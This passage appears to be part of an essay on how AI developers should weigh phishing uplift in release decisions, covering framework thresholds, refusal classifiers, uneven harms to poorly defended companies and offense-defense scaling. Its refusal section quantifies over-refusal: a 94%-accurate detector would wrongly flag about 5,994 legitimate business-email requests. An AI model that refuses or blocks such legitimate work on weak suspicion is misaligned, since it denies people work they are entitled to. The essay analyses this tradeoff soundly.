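Developers' frameworks typically cover a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks, and a single phishing attack is usually not severe or irreversible. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint, according to Jackson and colleagues. Banks can recover some of the money, and companies can reset stolen passwords. If every increase in phishing could stop a release, developers might put less effort into preventing rarer attacks that could do far more damage.

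Jackson and colleagues reply that a focus on new and extreme attacks can miss gradual changes in common ones. Phishing is also a frequent first step in larger intrusions, so its direct losses understate its importance. Its total cost can also exceed the threshold in xAI's framework, which defines a catastrophic event partly by damage of more than $1 billion from certain kinds of attack. Business email compromise caused three times that much reported damage in 2025, spread over thousands of cases.

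The total is large enough that phishing should count in a release decision, but that doesn't justify treating phishing like an attack on a power grid. Society can respond to a rise in phishing as it happens by changing filters or payment rules, and a developer can tighten its safeguards after release. A lower threshold that triggers monitoring or early access for defenders would therefore suit phishing better than one that can only stop a release. Withholding a model would make sense only for a large increase in phishing that weaker measures couldn't reduce.

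### Whether refusals can help

Either a supplier or a thief may ask for a polite email about new bank details. The Forum considers malicious intent very difficult to detect in cybersecurity, and says screening often requires context such as who is asking and what the target is. It adds that training a model to refuse changes its behaviour without removing the underlying ability.

Jackson and colleagues describe a detector of malicious requests that averaged 94% accuracy on requests for phishing emails. Suppose phishing operators make 100 of 100,000 requests for help with business emails, and the detector is right 94% of the time on both malicious and legitimate requests. It would catch 94 of the operators' requests and wrongly flag 5,994 legitimate ones, so only about one flag in 65 would be correct. A developer that refused every flagged request would annoy many customers.

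Refusals can still be worthwhile without catching everything. If safeguards prevent a share r of operators' use of the new model, the monthly change in the example becomes

7 × (1 − r) − 5a

For the release to add no compromises, safeguards would have to prevent 29% of the misuse at full adoption and 71% at 40% adoption. Refusals may prevent 29% more easily among beginners than among professionals, because beginners have less experience finding alternatives.

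Refusals also have a limited effect, because operators who can't use the new model can go back to an open-weight one. Even perfect safeguards would leave between 43 and 48 compromises a month. As open-weight models catch up, the 7 shrinks towards zero and the safeguards prevent fewer compromises. For phishing, refusing obvious requests and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns is probably better than trying to judge every business email by its text.

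### Whether gains for some companies offset losses for others

The total number of compromises can fall while some companies become much worse off. Suppose that companies with security teams suffer 30 compromises a month and companies without them suffer 18. After a release, the first group uses the new model well and suffers 20, but the second group can't use it and suffers 26. The total has fallen from 48 to 46, yet companies without security teams suffer 44% more compromises.

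The case for accepting this release is that the 10 attacks it prevents would also have had victims. Attacks on large companies harm their customers and employees, and an operator can use a hijacked account there to deceive smaller suppliers. A developer that rejected every release that made one group worse off would have to accept more attacks overall.

The companies that lose from the release, though, had no say in it. They may also be less able to survive a theft, and they may become more attractive targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If this is also true of phishing targets, some poorly defended companies have been safe only because operators lacked the time to write to them, and a model can remove that protection.

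*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable, because attacks have many different outcomes. It argues that the aim should be to shift the balance towards defence, whichever side currently has the advantage. These are good reasons not to rely only on a total, but a developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

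The developer should count benefits to defenders, on two conditions. It should report companies without security staff separately and cap the rise in their compromises. It should also count only the protection that companies are likely to have during the chosen period, not what they could have if everyone bought the right product. In the example, the developer could meet both conditions by working with mail providers, whose filters protect small customers automatically. If that prevented 8 of the 26 compromises, companies without security staff would be no worse off.

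### How the balance may change with scale

The result of one experiment may not hold as both sides use models more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats an attack's expected success as a function of the attacker's and defender's investments, and examines what happens when both grow. In its models of ground invasions and of attacks that use undiscovered software flaws, growth favours the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. Attackers can exploit many gaps in the defence at first, but few remain once defenders have covered nearly everything.

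A simple calculation shows how this could work for phishing. Suppose operators can reach a share x of 100 companies with good tailored emails, and a share y of the companies has a defence that stops them. If operators choose companies at random, the number exposed is

100 × x × (1 − y)

| Companies reached and companies defended | Companies exposed |
|---|---|
| 10% each | 9 |
| 30% each | 21 |
| 50% each | 25 |
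| 70% each | 21 |
| 90% each | 9 |

A model that raises both shares from 10% to 30% more than doubles the number of exposed companies, but one that raises both from 70% to 90% reduces the number by more than half. A developer that measured only one of these changes might wrongly generalize from it, expecting every later model to help operators or concluding that releases are always safe.

Garfinkel and Dafoe didn't study phishing, which may not follow this pattern. They note that missile defence probably doesn't. A software flaw normally stays fixed once a company has patched it, but an employee who ignores one deceptive email may still click on the next. Operators can also write to many people at the same company. If a company's defences have a 95% chance of stopping each email and an operator writes to 20 employees, the chance that at least one email gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.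 Defenders may therefore need almost complete coverage before further growth helps them.

A developer can't assume that harm from an early release will reverse once enough companies adopt the model. It can repeat the test at several levels of adoption, and again when operators have better open-weight models, to see whether the number of compromises is falling.
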